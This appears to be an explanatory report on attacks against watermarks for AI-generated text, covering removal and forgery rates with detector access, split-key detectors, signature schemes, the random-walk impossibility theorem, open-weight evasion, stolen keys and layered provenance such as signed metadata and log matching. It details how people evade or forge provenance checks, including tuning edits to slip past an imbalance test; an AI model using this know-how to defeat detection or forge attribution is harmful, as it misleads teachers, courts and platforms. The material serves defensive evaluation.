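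The attackers either rephrased the whole text with a 3-billion-parameter model or replaced one word in ten. For forgery, they made the same kinds of changes to human-written answers. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the four watermarks when the detector covered every key.

| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no answers | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70–95% | 81–99% | 99.5–100% |
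| Removal by replacing 10% of words | 1.5–34% | 1.6–40% | 16–99% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0–0.4% | 0.3–1.1% | 6–79% |
| Forgery by replacing 10% of words | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% | 1.3–56% |

Yes-or-no answers from the detector raised the success rate of rephrasing by 4 to 11 percentage points. They also reduced the damage to the text by about 15% on the study's similarity measure, because the attacker could stop as soon as the watermark was gone.

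Access to a detector's token scores made rephrasing almost certain to work, but it made a bigger difference to attackers who wanted to keep most of the wording. With a single Gumbel-max key, replacing one word in ten removed the watermark from 1.5% of texts without detector access and from 72% with token scores.

Forgery success stayed near chance when the detector gave only yes-or-no answers. Text written by a person starts far below the threshold, so the detector returns "no" after nearly every change, and the attacker can't tell which changes helped. Token scores give the attacker that information, and they raised the success rate to 79% for the green-list method with one key.

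### One public key and one private key

Milis and colleagues propose making only half of the watermark publicly detectable. For each token, the software chooses between two keys with equal probability. The provider releases a detector for one key and keeps the other key private. The provider's own detector combines the scores under both keys to measure the whole signal.

The public detector has only about half the signal, which makes it less reliable for honest users. It caught 91% of unaltered watermarked answers, while the provider's detector caught 98.3%. When given only the first 100 tokens, the public detector caught 25% and the provider's caught 58%.

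An attacker who edits according to the public detector's scores damages the public half of the watermark more than the private half, and the provider can test for this imbalance. At each position, the software subtracts the token's score under the private key from its score under the public key, and adds up the differences. If nobody has tampered with the text, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The software therefore randomly flips the signs of the differences 50,000 times and counts how often the new total is at least as extreme as the original. If 20 of the new totals are, the p-value is 21 in 50,001, or about 0.0004, and the provider concludes that someone has tampered with the text.

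The provider first checks the combined score. If it is too low to indicate a watermark, the provider tests whether the public half is suspiciously weak, which would suggest removal. If it is high enough, the provider tests whether the public half is suspiciously strong, which would suggest forgery. Unmarked text can be wrongly flagged in two ways, so a university that checks 10,000 honest essays should expect about 10 false reports of a watermark and about 10 false reports that a student removed one.

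The next table shows how the design performed against attackers who replaced words in text watermarked with TextSeal, which uses Gumbel-max with two keys. "Passes the provider" means the text passed both of the provider's tests.

| Words replaced | Removal, no detector: passes the provider | Removal, token scores: passes the public detector | Removal, token scores: passes the provider | Forgery, token scores: passes the public detector | Forgery, token scores: passes the provider |
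|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 92% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| 10% | 7% | 99.8% | 32% | 56% | 18% |
| 20% | 27% | 99.9% | 3% | 99% | 19% |
| 40% | 77% | 99.9% | 0.6% | 99.9% | 0% |

Token scores helped removal when the attacker changed few words. With heavier editing, an attacker with no detector did much better, because random replacements weaken both halves equally and leave no imbalance. Rephrasing showed the same pattern. Without a detector, 82% of rephrased texts passed the provider's tests, compared with at most 63% for equally heavy rewrites that used token scores. At most 23% of forgeries made by rephrasing passed the provider's tests.

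The researchers repeated the word-replacement attacks in 17 languages, replacing one word in five. On average, 20% of removals and 18% of forgeries passed the provider's tests, but the rates varied widely, with 1.4% of removals passing in English and 64% in Hindi, where the watermark was weaker to begin with. Each language had fewer than 100 texts, so its figures are rough. The design also worked with the green-list method and SynthID-Text, though small, targeted word edits still removed more marks than random ones.

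Milis and colleagues also tried to make ordinary paraphrasing leave an imbalance. They gave the public key a context of ten tokens and the private key a context of three, so that rewriting would damage the public half of the watermark faster than the private half. But the public half then contributed little to the combined score, and the provider missed more texts. At one level of rewriting, the share of texts that escaped detection rose from 75% to 90%.

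### Attackers who keep the imbalance small

An attacker who knows about the second test can aim to stop within a narrow range. Stopping as soon as the public detector no longer flags the text usually leaves enough of the private half for the provider to detect, while going much further makes the two halves noticeably unequal. Milis and colleagues tested careful attackers who went moderately past the public threshold and then stopped.

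When attackers carefully removed the watermark by editing words, 31% of texts passed the provider's tests, compared with 3% when attackers ignored the second test. Without a detector, 26% passed, and those texts changed twice as much on the similarity measure. Careful rephrasing succeeded on 99% of texts, compared with 81% without a detector. This reduces the share of texts that the provider catches from 19% to 1%, though the study describes the gain as slight.

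When attackers could see the detector's scores, careful forgery by word edits passed the provider's tests 45% of the time, up from 19%. This is the strongest evidence against releasing a detector that returns scores, because the provider would accept nearly half of these forgeries as genuine even after checking them with its private key.

Attackers who can query the detector need at least a score for the whole text, because yes-or-no answers leave them guessing how far past the threshold to go. At the largest editing budget, the best attempt using yes-or-no answers passed the provider's tests on 68% of texts. An attacker who made every edit the budget allowed, without using the detector, passed on 75%. The attempts that used the detector changed the text slightly less, and none triggered the imbalance test.

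Watermark stealing also avoids the imbalance, because an attacker who learns from the model's outputs learns both halves. In this study, stealing forged most texts when the context was two tokens but at most 3% when it was three. Querying the public detector sped up the learning but revealed only the public half, and the resulting texts were no more likely to pass the provider's tests.

### Could detectors be public?

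Milis and colleagues conclude that watermark detection could be public, partly because they consider removal already easy. This is true at 360 tokens, where two other small rewriting models removed the watermark from about 99% of texts without a detector. Removal is harder in longer texts. When the provider scored about 1,500 tokens of rephrased text together in its tests, only 10% escaped detection at a moderate level of rewriting and 51% at a heavier one. At 3,000 tokens, the figures were 0.2% and 15%. A detector could therefore help someone rewriting a dissertation much more than someone rewriting a forum answer, but the study did not measure this.

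Querying the detector also lets attackers check whether they have removed the watermark, a benefit that success rates don't measure. Without a detector, rephrasing removed the single-key Gumbel-max watermark from 70% of texts, but a student could not tell whether theirs was among them. With yes-or-no answers from the detector, the rate rose to 81%, and the other 19% of students would know to keep rewriting or not hand the essay in. A split key makes attackers less certain. When they replaced words until the public detector stopped flagging the text, 99% of texts eventually passed it, but only 10% passed the provider's combined test.

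That protection depends on who holds the private key. If a school uses only the public detector, a student whose text passes it faces no further check. Milis and colleagues suggest licensing the full detector to trusted partners such as social media platforms, regulators and plagiarism checkers, so the most reliable checks would still be private.

The same is true for forgery. A forged text that passes the public detector looks genuine to everyone without the private key, so the provider would have to announce that its public tool was wrong and ask people to believe a test they couldn't run. Fairoze and colleagues raised this conflict of interest.

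Releasing only yes-or-no answers kept forgery near chance in these tests, but the attackers used the answers only to decide when to stop. A determined forger might learn more from a text exactly at the threshold, where changing one word can flip the answer and reveal as much about that word as a score would. The study did not test such an attacker, but it suggests answering at random whenever the score is close to the threshold as a defence.

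A detector can mislead readers even when it correctly finds a watermark, because someone may have altered the text after it was generated. Pang and colleagues had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in each watermarked text to make it false or reverse its meaning. The detector still flagged 94% of the altered texts at the usual threshold of 4. In one passage about Alan Turing, the attacker changed his birth year from 1912 to 1950 and his nationality from British to American, and the score stayed at 5.98. This attack needs no access to the detector, but a public detector would make the altered text more convincing.

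The main argument for a public detector is that most people who share AI-generated text don't tamper with it. Milis and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to know whether a personal AI agent wrote an email they received. A public detector would let them check without applying to the provider, and other companies could build it into their own tools. The results support releasing a yes-or-no detector for half of the watermark in cases like this, but the support is much weaker where the person being checked has a reason to evade the test.

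### Signatures that anyone can check

Digital signatures solve a similar problem for ordinary documents. The author signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with a matching public key that cannot be used to sign. Fairoze and colleagues hide such a signature in the words of a text.

The model first writes a short passage normally, and the software signs a hash of it. The signature is 328 bits long in the most compact version. To embed each bit, the software draws the next few characters from the model and hashes them. It redraws until the hash matches the bit, which takes two tries on average. The verifier recomputes the hashes to recover the signature, then checks it against the first passage.

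The public key doesn't help a forger, who can only copy a passage that the provider's model wrote. But one signature took about 1,000 tokens, far more than a product review or a short answer. The signed passage must also stay intact, because changing a single character changes its hash. For this reason, no signature of this kind survived the attacks by Ng and colleagues. Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge both the length and the ease of removal, and recommend the method for long texts that nobody is likely to attack.

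*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) proposes a signature that tolerates small changes. The provider signs a hash that lets a verifier calculate whether two passages are close, even without the original. The verifier can also recover the original passage, so a teacher could see the text a student copied and judge how much the student changed it.

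Lin and colleagues prove that their design works but did not build it, and the proof covers only substitutions in fixed blocks of text. Adding one word would shift everything after it out of alignment. In the version that anyone can verify, the share of changes that the signature tolerates also shrinks as the blocks get longer. They acknowledge that their measure of closeness may not cover many removal attacks.

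*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker who holds the detection key can easily find much smaller edits that remove an existing watermark. The paper describes a watermark that survives a limited share of insertions, deletions and substitutions even against this attacker, if a new mathematical conjecture is true. The guaranteed share grows roughly with the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy cuts it by a factor of about 128. It would be very small for factual text and code, where current models leave little entropy.

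In *DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the provider signs a short entry in a public registry, and each token in the text gives weak evidence for or against that entry. A verifier adds up this evidence, so it can tolerate some errors and doesn't need to recover a whole signature. In tests with 30 prompts per setting, the verifier accepted at least 29 of 30 watermarked texts after each of eight kinds of editing or copying, and it accepted no unmarked text. Tests this small can't rule out a false positive rate of a few percent, which would be far too high to justify accusing students.

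The votes are also public, so anyone could write new text that agrees with an existing entry. A valid result therefore shows that the provider signed the entry but does not prove that the provider's model wrote the text.

Image watermarking faces a similar problem. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* that no existing scheme is at once robust, unforgeable and open to public checking. Their own design would need software that reliably recognises when two images look alike, but attackers can fool the best programs available.

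*PVMark* (2025) offers a more modest improvement. The provider keeps its key secret but publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it ran the detector correctly on a given text without revealing the key. This works with both the green-list method and SynthID-Text. In the court example, the judge would no longer have to take the company's word for the result. The company would still have to agree to run the test, and the proof does not prevent removal.

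### Limiting queries and users

A provider can also limit how many queries people make, which works best against attacks that need many. The 18,000 queries in the earlier calculation would stand out in any account's records.

Query limits do little against an attacker who uses the detector only to learn when to stop rephrasing. Each attempt takes one query with a yes-or-no answer, so a student may need only a handful. A daily limit low enough to prevent this would also stop a teacher from checking 30 essays. The provider could instead limit how many versions of the same text someone submits, as Zhang and colleagues assume it would. This wouldn't affect the teacher, whose essays are all different, but the provider would have to keep a record of submitted texts, which brings back the privacy problem that a public detector is supposed to solve.

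Restricting the detector to vetted users lets its operator trace misuse and withdraw access, but attackers can sometimes still get its answers. If a school's submission system shows students the result before the deadline and lets them upload a new version, every student has a yes-or-no detector. The school can prevent this by showing results only to staff, but a student who is accused will then need another way to see and challenge the evidence.

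## Attackers whom no watermark can stop

Most attacks work better against some watermarks than others, but Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no design can resist an attacker with two abilities they consider realistic. Other attackers have no watermark to remove because they use a different model or run the same model without the watermarking software. An attacker who steals the key can remove the watermark or forge it.

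### The impossibility argument

Zhang and colleagues distinguish weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark survives only certain changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. A strong one survives anything that an attacker with limited computing power can do without making the text much worse. Their proof rules out only strong watermarks, and they accept that weak ones can still, for example, keep synthetic text out of training data or make cheating less convenient.

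A student who needs an essay on the French Revolution can use any essay that would get the same grade as the model's, even if it isn't a reworded copy. The proof therefore requires the attacker's text to answer the prompt as well as the original does, but not to preserve its meaning.

The attacker must be able to tell whether a changed text is at least as good an answer as the original. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an answer is usually no harder than writing it, and that the attacker could even ask the watermarked model to grade the text.

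The attacker must also be able to make small random changes to the text, such as replacing a few words. Only some of these changes need to preserve or improve the text's quality, because the attacker discards the rest. A much weaker model than the one that wrote the text can therefore make them.

With both abilities, the attacker can change the text repeatedly, each time continuing from the last version that was good enough. This is a random walk, and it resembles shuffling a pack of cards. One shuffle leaves much of the original order in place, but after enough shuffles nobody can tell how the pack started. After enough changes, the text likewise contains no information about the original, and so none about the key used to watermark it.

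The final step relies on the detector's false positive rate. A provider needs a detector that rarely flags text written without the key, and the text at the end of a long walk is as unrelated to the key as any human essay. If the false positive rate is 1%, the detector misses the text 99% of the time. The provider could catch more of these texts only by also falsely accusing more people.

Some prompts, such as a request to solve a set of equations in a fixed format, have only one good answer, so any change makes the text worse. But watermarking also requires several good answers, so Zhang and colleagues expect their assumption to hold wherever watermarking is possible.

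### The theorem's conditions

The theorem has three conditions. The detector's false positive rate on any given text must be at most ε over the random choice of key. Each small change must preserve quality with a probability of at least p. Finally, the changes must let the attacker get from any good text to any other without passing through a worse one, and the walk must not cycle through the good texts with a fixed period.

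Under these conditions, an attacker who knows neither the key nor the scheme removes the watermark with a probability of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the false positive rate. If that rate is 10%, the attack succeeds about 45% of the time. The number of attempts is proportional to t/p, where t is the mixing time (the number of steps before the starting text stops mattering) and p is the probability that a change preserves quality. If half the changes preserve quality, each step takes two attempts on average.

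The factor of one half appears because the theorem assumes connections only among texts at least as good as a typical watermarked answer. The guarantee doesn't cover the roughly half of watermarked answers below that level. If poorer texts are also connected, the success rate rises towards 1 − ε.

The theorem doesn't give a value for t. Harel-Canada and colleagues use a standard bound,

t ≤ C · 1/(1 − g) · log(1/(π·d)),

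where C is a constant, π is the long-run probability of the least likely text, and d is how far from full independence the attacker is willing to stop. The number g lies between 0 and 1 and measures how slowly the influence of the starting text fades. The enormous number of possible texts matters little, because it enters only through a logarithm. The value of g matters far more, since the factor 1/(1 − g) is 10 when g = 0.9 and 10,000 when g = 0.9999. Nobody can calculate g for real text, because the calculation needs a table with a row for every possible answer. The theorem therefore guarantees that the attack works eventually, but "eventually" could mean an hour or a century.

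Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on 200-token news articles by Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. The average score fell from z = 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list method and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram. The average for a third scheme, which preserves the model's probabilities, also fell below the usual 5% significance threshold. GPT-4 preferred the originals by less than 0.1 on a scale where 1 means a strong preference in every comparison. That figure covers only texts from which the attack had removed the mark, so it doesn't show how often the attack failed.

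The small model that made the changes could not write articles of the same quality. When the researchers had it write 40 from scratch, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version every time. The attack therefore depended on its judge of quality, which proved to be its weakest part in later tests.

### Testing the assumptions in 2025

*Sandcastles in the Storm*, published in May 2025, tested whether the two abilities exist in practice. Harel-Canada and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B write 270 watermarked texts for prompts about education, journalism and creative writing. The watermarks were the green-list method, SIR and Adaptive, which marks text only where the model has a wide choice of words. They attacked the texts with seven kinds of edit, from swapping single words to paraphrasing the whole document, in walks of 100 to 1,000 steps.

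Researchers tested whether the starting text stops mattering after a long enough walk. They took two answers to the same prompt, ran a walk from one, and asked a language model which answer the final text came from. If the starting text no longer mattered, the model would be right only half the time. They asked it twice in each of 4,555 tests, and it gave conflicting answers in 53. GPT-4o settled all but four of those, and a third model settled the last four. All the final verdicts were correct, so every text could still be traced to its origin.

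This is good evidence that the walks had not finished mixing, but a text can lose its watermark and still be traceable. A model can recognise an essay by its argument and examples, while the detector tests only for the pattern set by the key. Full mixing guarantees removal, but a watermark can also be removed without it. In the study's own removal tests, rewriting one sentence at a time removed SIR's watermark from 75% of texts.

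The study's best automatic judge, a version of GPT-4o trained on human verdicts, had an F1 score of 77.4 out of 100, a measure that penalizes both wrongly approved and wrongly rejected edits. Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that checking may be harder than writing for language models because they learn to produce plausible text from polished writing and are rarely trained on drafts with corrections.

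If one accepted edit in a hundred did lasting damage, a walk of 150 accepted edits would have a 78% chance of including at least one damaging edit. The trained GPT-4o was also too expensive to consult at every step, so the attacks used a cheaper judge with an F1 score of 69.8. People thought about a third of the edits it approved had made the text worse.

Guided by this judge, the walks removed the watermark from 26% of texts on average. An attacker who could have stopped when the detector's score was lowest would have succeeded on 36%. Ten volunteers then compared the originals with up to 20 successful removals for each combination of watermark and edit type. They judged only about 40% of the removals to be at least as good as the originals, which lowered the average success rate to about 10%.

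These averages include methods that an attacker would soon abandon. Swapping single words, for instance, never removed Adaptive's watermark, but it counts as much in the average as the best method. The table shows the most effective of the seven edit types for each scheme.

| Watermark | Best removal rate | Best rate after human review |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 45% | 18% |
| Green list | 57% | 23% |
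| SIR | 75% | 49% |

An attacker who knows which edits work against which scheme would do two to five times better than the 10% average, but each of these figures is based on at most 20 human verdicts.

### What the 2025 tests leave standing

The tests undermine the claim that the random walk is a practical way to remove watermarks with the models of 2024 and 2025. The walk was unreliable and also slow. One kind of whole-document edit took 213 seconds per step, so 100 steps on one text would take about six hours. The study tests whether the theorem's assumptions describe current tools and doesn't dispute the proof, so the theorem still holds. Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that the walk might reach its end point given unlimited steps, and that better judges could make the attack viable.

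They also raise an objection that better tools might not overcome. Suppose that *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers to a request for a story. Turning one into the other by small edits would produce muddled stories along the way, which a strict judge would reject. Good texts may therefore form separate groups that small edits cannot connect, which would break the theorem's third condition. An attacker could accept a temporary drop in quality or make larger changes to move between groups.

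The objection does little to defend watermarks in word choice, because thousands of differently worded versions of *Star Wars* lie on the same island and most of them carry no watermark. It would be stronger if the key determined the plot, since every story on an island might then carry the watermark. The sentence-meaning schemes described earlier are a modest step in that direction.

No published study seems to have repeated the *Sandcastles* tests with the strongest models of 2026. *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* (2026) compared a random walk with a newer attack and found the walk weaker on four of five schemes. Ordinary single-pass rewriting has also removed watermarks from far more texts than these walks did, so attackers currently have little reason to use the walk. The theorem matters more to designers, since it implies that a watermark that survives today's rewriting tools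 may not stay secure.

Zhang and colleagues expected better models to help the attacker. In a thought experiment, a user asks for a good answer that also meets an arbitrary condition, chosen so that only one good answer meets it. A model that could comply would have to give that answer, so it could not embed a watermark. The models of November 2023 could not check such a condition, and their actual attack doesn't use one.

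Better models also make the walk less necessary. The theorem assumes an attacker who can recognise a good essay but can't write one, and open models now write well enough that few attackers fit that description.

### Attackers with another model

Removal studies usually leave out attackers who have an unwatermarked model that writes as well as the watermarked one, since they have no watermark to remove. The number of attackers left out depends on how good the available unwatermarked models are.

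Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding how long ago a closed model first matched each open model's score on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

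Someone who switches to an open model to avoid a watermark therefore gives up about three months of progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released about a month after Anthropic began watermarking its new models. Any Claude model more than a few months old now has an open equivalent, and many people were happy to use those Claude models for essays.

These indexes measure general ability rather than writing quality, so they may misstate the gap for any one kind of writing. A product review or a school essay probably doesn't need the best model available. A three-month gap may matter more for hard programming tasks, but watermarks in code are weak, so programmers have less reason to switch to an unwatermarked model.

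The detector is still correct under substitution, because an essay written with an open model has no Claude watermark. But a school that treats a negative result as a sign of honesty will mistakenly clear every student who used another model.

Many people use open models through a hosting company, which can add its own watermark as it generates the text, and in the EU may have to. According to the European Commission, the legal duty to mark AI content falls only on providers of AI systems, meaning finished services, although companies that provide only models can sign the code of practice voluntarily. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model therefore has the duty, but the company that published the weights doesn't. People who run the weights on their own computers can choose whether to watermark the text.

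### Open weights and marks built into them

Anyone who has a model's weights, whether they downloaded an open model or stole a closed one, can generate text without the kind of watermark that Google and Anthropic use. To keep the text traceable in either case, a developer has to build the watermark into the weights.

One way to build a watermark into a model's weights is to train the model on watermarked text until it produces the pattern without help. Another, called GaussMark, adds random noise to some of the weights and then tests whether a text fits the altered model. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) alters only the last layer, which gives every token its raw score. It groups contexts by meaning and favours a different green list for each group, so a paraphrased sentence should tend to keep the same list. On two open models with 7 billion parameters, its detector caught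 at least 99% of unaltered watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

The *OpenStamp* detector measures how much more probable a text is under the watermarked weights than under the originals. The developer must keep the original weights secret, because anyone who has both versions can subtract one from the other and recover the watermark pattern. The method can't protect a model whose original weights are already public. Bakshi and colleagues released watermarked copies of four popular open models, but these are only demonstrations, since anyone can use the unmarked originals instead.

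People who download a model often change it for ordinary reasons. They store the weights less precisely to save memory, delete some of them, merge the model with another, or retrain it for a particular job. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested these four changes and, according to Bakshi and colleagues, found that no existing mark remained detectable afterwards. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) has since proposed the first mark designed specifically to survive merging.

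*WoE Wrote It?*, published in August 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on retraining. It watermarks mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into many small networks called experts and send each token through only a few. The developer uses a secret number to select three experts and trains them to favour a green list. To check a text, the developer runs it through a private copy of the model to see where the three experts were active, then counts the green tokens that follow. Across eight open models, the detector caught 92.5% of watermarked 300-token texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and the models' average accuracy on standard tests fell by 0.4 percentage points.

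The researchers then retrained two of the models for 1,000 steps on ordinary web text, as an attacker might do to try to overwrite the watermark. They did the same with two older methods.

| Where the mark is | Detected before retraining | Detected after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Three secret experts | 92–95% | 60–66% |
| All the weights, trained to imitate a green list | 86–90% | 17–19% |
| One layer, as random noise | 86–88% | 37–39% |

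Detection of the three-expert method fell mostly in the first 500 steps of retraining, then levelled off. The test used only one retraining recipe, which was not aimed at the watermark, and an attacker who has the weights can try as many others as they like. *WoE Wrote It?* also tested a more direct attack that switches off every expert that could carry the watermark. This removed the watermark almost completely but lowered the models' accuracy by 5 to 6 points, so the attacker would have been better off with a slightly older, unwatermarked model.

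Storing the weights less precisely did little damage to the mark, with detection still at 86–90% at the lowest precision tested. The mark also passed to a new model trained on the marked model's output, and the detector caught 79–81% of the new model's texts. This could help a company show that a competitor had copied its model. But paraphrasing with another model cut detection to 35–57%, so building a mark into the weights doesn't protect the text from rewriting.

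Users also control how the model picks each token, which can cause false accusations. When the researchers made unwatermarked models always choose the most probable token, the detector wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the models' texts, because its threshold was based on ordinary random sampling.

According to JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*, an early draft of the EU's code of practice suggested that developers of open-weight models build watermarks into the weights during training. This would make honest services easier to trace, because a company that built a chatbot on the model would get a watermark without adding one. But it would do little about deliberate evasion, because nobody can recall the unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

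### A stolen key

The guarantees of schemes such as *PURA* hold only while the key stays secret. Google's and Anthropic's kind of watermark uses the key for every token, so the key has to be available to the detector and wherever the model runs.

A stolen key makes removal much easier. In the earlier 200-token green-list example with a context length of 1, an attacker editing at random has to change about 22% of the tokens. An attacker with the key can see which tokens are green and needs at most about 16 well-chosen changes, or 8%. The stress test by Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum showed that meaning-based schemes hold up better.

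For a provider, forgery is the more serious danger. A thief can run an open model with the provider's key and published algorithm, and the output will carry a genuine watermark. A statistical test could not distinguish this text from the provider's own, whereas detectors often reject forgeries pieced together from stolen statistics. The thief could attribute a bomb threat to Claude, or get an innocent student accused of cheating by putting watermarked sentences in their essay.

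Even if the thief forges nothing, anyone accused because of the watermark can point out that somebody else had the key. Replacing the key doesn't remove that doubt for texts written under the old one, possibly all of them if the provider doesn't know when the theft happened.

Separate keys for writing and checking the mark would limit the damage from a leak. With a signature scheme like that of Lin and colleagues, a key leaked from a school or a fact-checker could not be used for forgery. With a green list or SynthID-Text, the detector's key can also be used to write the mark, so a leak from any partner that runs its own copy of the detector would allow forgery. A company can avoid this risk by keeping the detector on its own servers, but its partners then have less privacy.

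Developers who build watermarks into a model's weights have more secrets to keep. The developer of a three-expert mark has to protect both the number that selected the experts and the original, unmarked weights. An attacker who obtains the original weights can compare them with the marked weights to find the altered experts, or use the unmarked model instead.

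## What a second layer of marking adds

No watermark works against every attacker, so providers back watermarks up with other evidence. Anthropic, for example, watermarks Claude's text and attaches signed metadata to files Claude processes. A layer is any mark or record that someone can check on its own.

"Layering" can mean four things. A provider may combine different kinds of evidence, such as a watermark, signed metadata and a log of everything its model has written. It may put several watermarks into the same text. It may pair a robust watermark, which survives editing, with a fragile one, which editing breaks, so that the loss of the fragile mark reveals tampering. Or it may layer adaptively, adding and changing layers according to the setting or the attacks it observes.

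### When layers fail together

Suppose that after rewriting, the watermark survives in 30% of texts and the provider can still match 60% of all the texts to its log. If the two layers fail independently, both miss 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of the texts, so at least one catches 72%, which is 12 points more than the log catches alone. If the watermark survives only in texts that the log would match anyway, perhaps because they were lightly edited, the combined rate is 60% and the watermark adds nothing. If it survives only in texts that the log misses, the combined rate is 90%. Measuring what a second layer adds therefore requires testing both layers on the same texts, because the separate rates don't determine the combined rate.

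A second layer adds less against heavy rewriting, which damages both the watermark and the match to the provider's log. Switching to an open model defeats both completely, since the text has neither the provider's watermark nor an entry in its log. A second layer adds more when the two layers fail for unrelated reasons. For example, pasting a text elsewhere strips its metadata but leaves the watermark. Generated code carries almost no watermark, but a long program that someone copies unchanged would still match the log.

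A second test also adds false alarms. Two tests that each wrongly flag one text in a thousand will together wrongly flag about two in a thousand, unless they tend to flag the same texts. This matters most where marked text is rare. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one document in a thousand has a watermark, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of one in a thousand. In every million documents, it flags 900 marked ones and 999 unmarked ones, so only 47% of its flags are correct. A second test with the same false positive rate would roughly double the false alarms. Even if it caught every marked document that the first test missed, only a third of the flags would be correct.

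A provider can keep the total false alarm rate constant by making each test stricter, which lowers detection somewhat. It can also require both tests to agree. If the tests are independent, that cuts false alarms to one in a million, but in the rewriting example both layers would detect only 18% of the texts. A university deciding whether to accuse a student might accept that, while a developer cleaning training data would probably prefer to catch the 72% that at least one layer detects.

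### Signed metadata

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file that describes where the content came from and how it was edited. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The software that creates or edits the file writes this record, called a manifest, links it to the file with a hash, and signs it digitally. If anyone changes the record, the signature is no longer valid. Unlike a watermark detector, the signature check has no threshold, so unmarked text can't pass it by chance.

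Anyone can delete metadata. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that deterring this would require a checker to treat missing metadata as suspicious, which is reasonable only if human-made content carries metadata too. That can't work for free-form text, where metadata is always missing. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) note that C2PA covers text only inside formats that support metadata, such as Office documents and PDFs.

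A valid signature also doesn't prove that the record is true. It shows whose key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, so *From Forensics to Ecosystems* overstates the standard when it describes it as giving assurance that the signed information is accurate. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, demonstrated this with 500 AI-generated images. They put an invisible watermark in each image, then signed it with a record that mentioned an edit but not the AI origin, an omission the standard permits. The signature was valid and the detector found the watermark, yet the two checks pointed to opposite conclusions about who made the picture.

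The researchers then compared the two results for each image automatically. The check sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that they had first compressed, cropped or degraded. Easy conditions contributed to the perfect score, since one generator made all the images and nobody tried to remove the watermark. Still, the comparison is simple, and Nemecek and colleagues knew of no deployed system that made it. A Word file could hold the same contradiction if its metadata named a human author and its text had Claude's watermark. That wouldn't prove fraud, because the author might have pasted in a passage from Claude and written the rest.

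Young and colleagues recommend linking the layers by having the watermark carry an ID number that points to a stored copy of the signed record. A checker can then recover the record after a website has stripped it from the file. The watermark only has to identify the record, because the signature supplies the proof. Young and colleagues rate this combination as resistant to forgery and to stripping by websites, but they rate no combination as resistant to deliberate removal. The link also requires a watermark that can carry a message, as *PURA*'s can, whereas SynthID-Text gives a score but carries no ID.

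### Matching text against a log

A provider can also store everything its model writes and compare suspicious texts with those records. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed this as a defence against rewriting in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. The software finds the stored response most similar to the submitted text and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A paraphrase keeps most of the content, so it should still resemble its source.

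Krishna and colleagues tried two measures of similarity for matching a text to the log. One compares meanings. The other, a standard search-engine method called BM25, counts shared words, gives rare ones more weight, and did better. On answers of about 300 tokens from two older models, heavy paraphrasing cut detection of a green-list watermark to 51–56%, while BM25 still matched 97–98% of the texts, both at a false positive rate of 1%. The paper suggests combining the watermark with the log but gives their rates separately. Based on those rates, adding the log to the watermark raises detection by at least 42 percentage points, while adding the watermark to the log raises it by at most 3.

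Log matching also works on shorter texts than a watermark, which needs a few hundred tokens. Log matching caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when the query was 20 tokens long, but its performance began to level off at about 50 tokens.

A bigger log contains more text that an unrelated human essay might resemble, especially on popular topics. When the log grew from 1 million responses to 15 million, detection fell from 98.3% to 97.3% on text in the style of Project Gutenberg's books and from 90.0% to 80.4% on text in the style of Wikipedia. The paper estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT received 2 billion visits a month, so 15 million responses were only about five hours of its traffic. Only a provider could run the test at full size. A teacher could search a smaller part of the log by including only the weeks when students were working on the assignment.

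Storage is cheap. Krishna and colleagues estimated ChatGPT's output in 2023 at 5 terabytes a month, about what a portable hard disk holds. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the provider has to keep text that may repeat private information from users, and each answer from the detector reveals whether something similar is in the log. The paper suggests admitting only trusted users, limiting their queries and answering only yes or no. It also argues that detection could justify refusing some requests to delete data under the EU's privacy law, but this is the researchers' opinion and not a court ruling. OpenAI kept deleted chats for 30 days at the time. A log with that limit would not help detect an essay that a student generated two months before handing it in.

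A log match shows that the model produced the text, but not that the model composed it. If a language model has recited the Gettysburg Address, anyone who quotes it afterwards will match the log. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the model's training data to recognise such passages. That wouldn't help an honest student who asked Claude to proofread an essay, because nearly the whole essay would then be in the log. The watermark is better evidence in this case, since only the few corrections can carry it.

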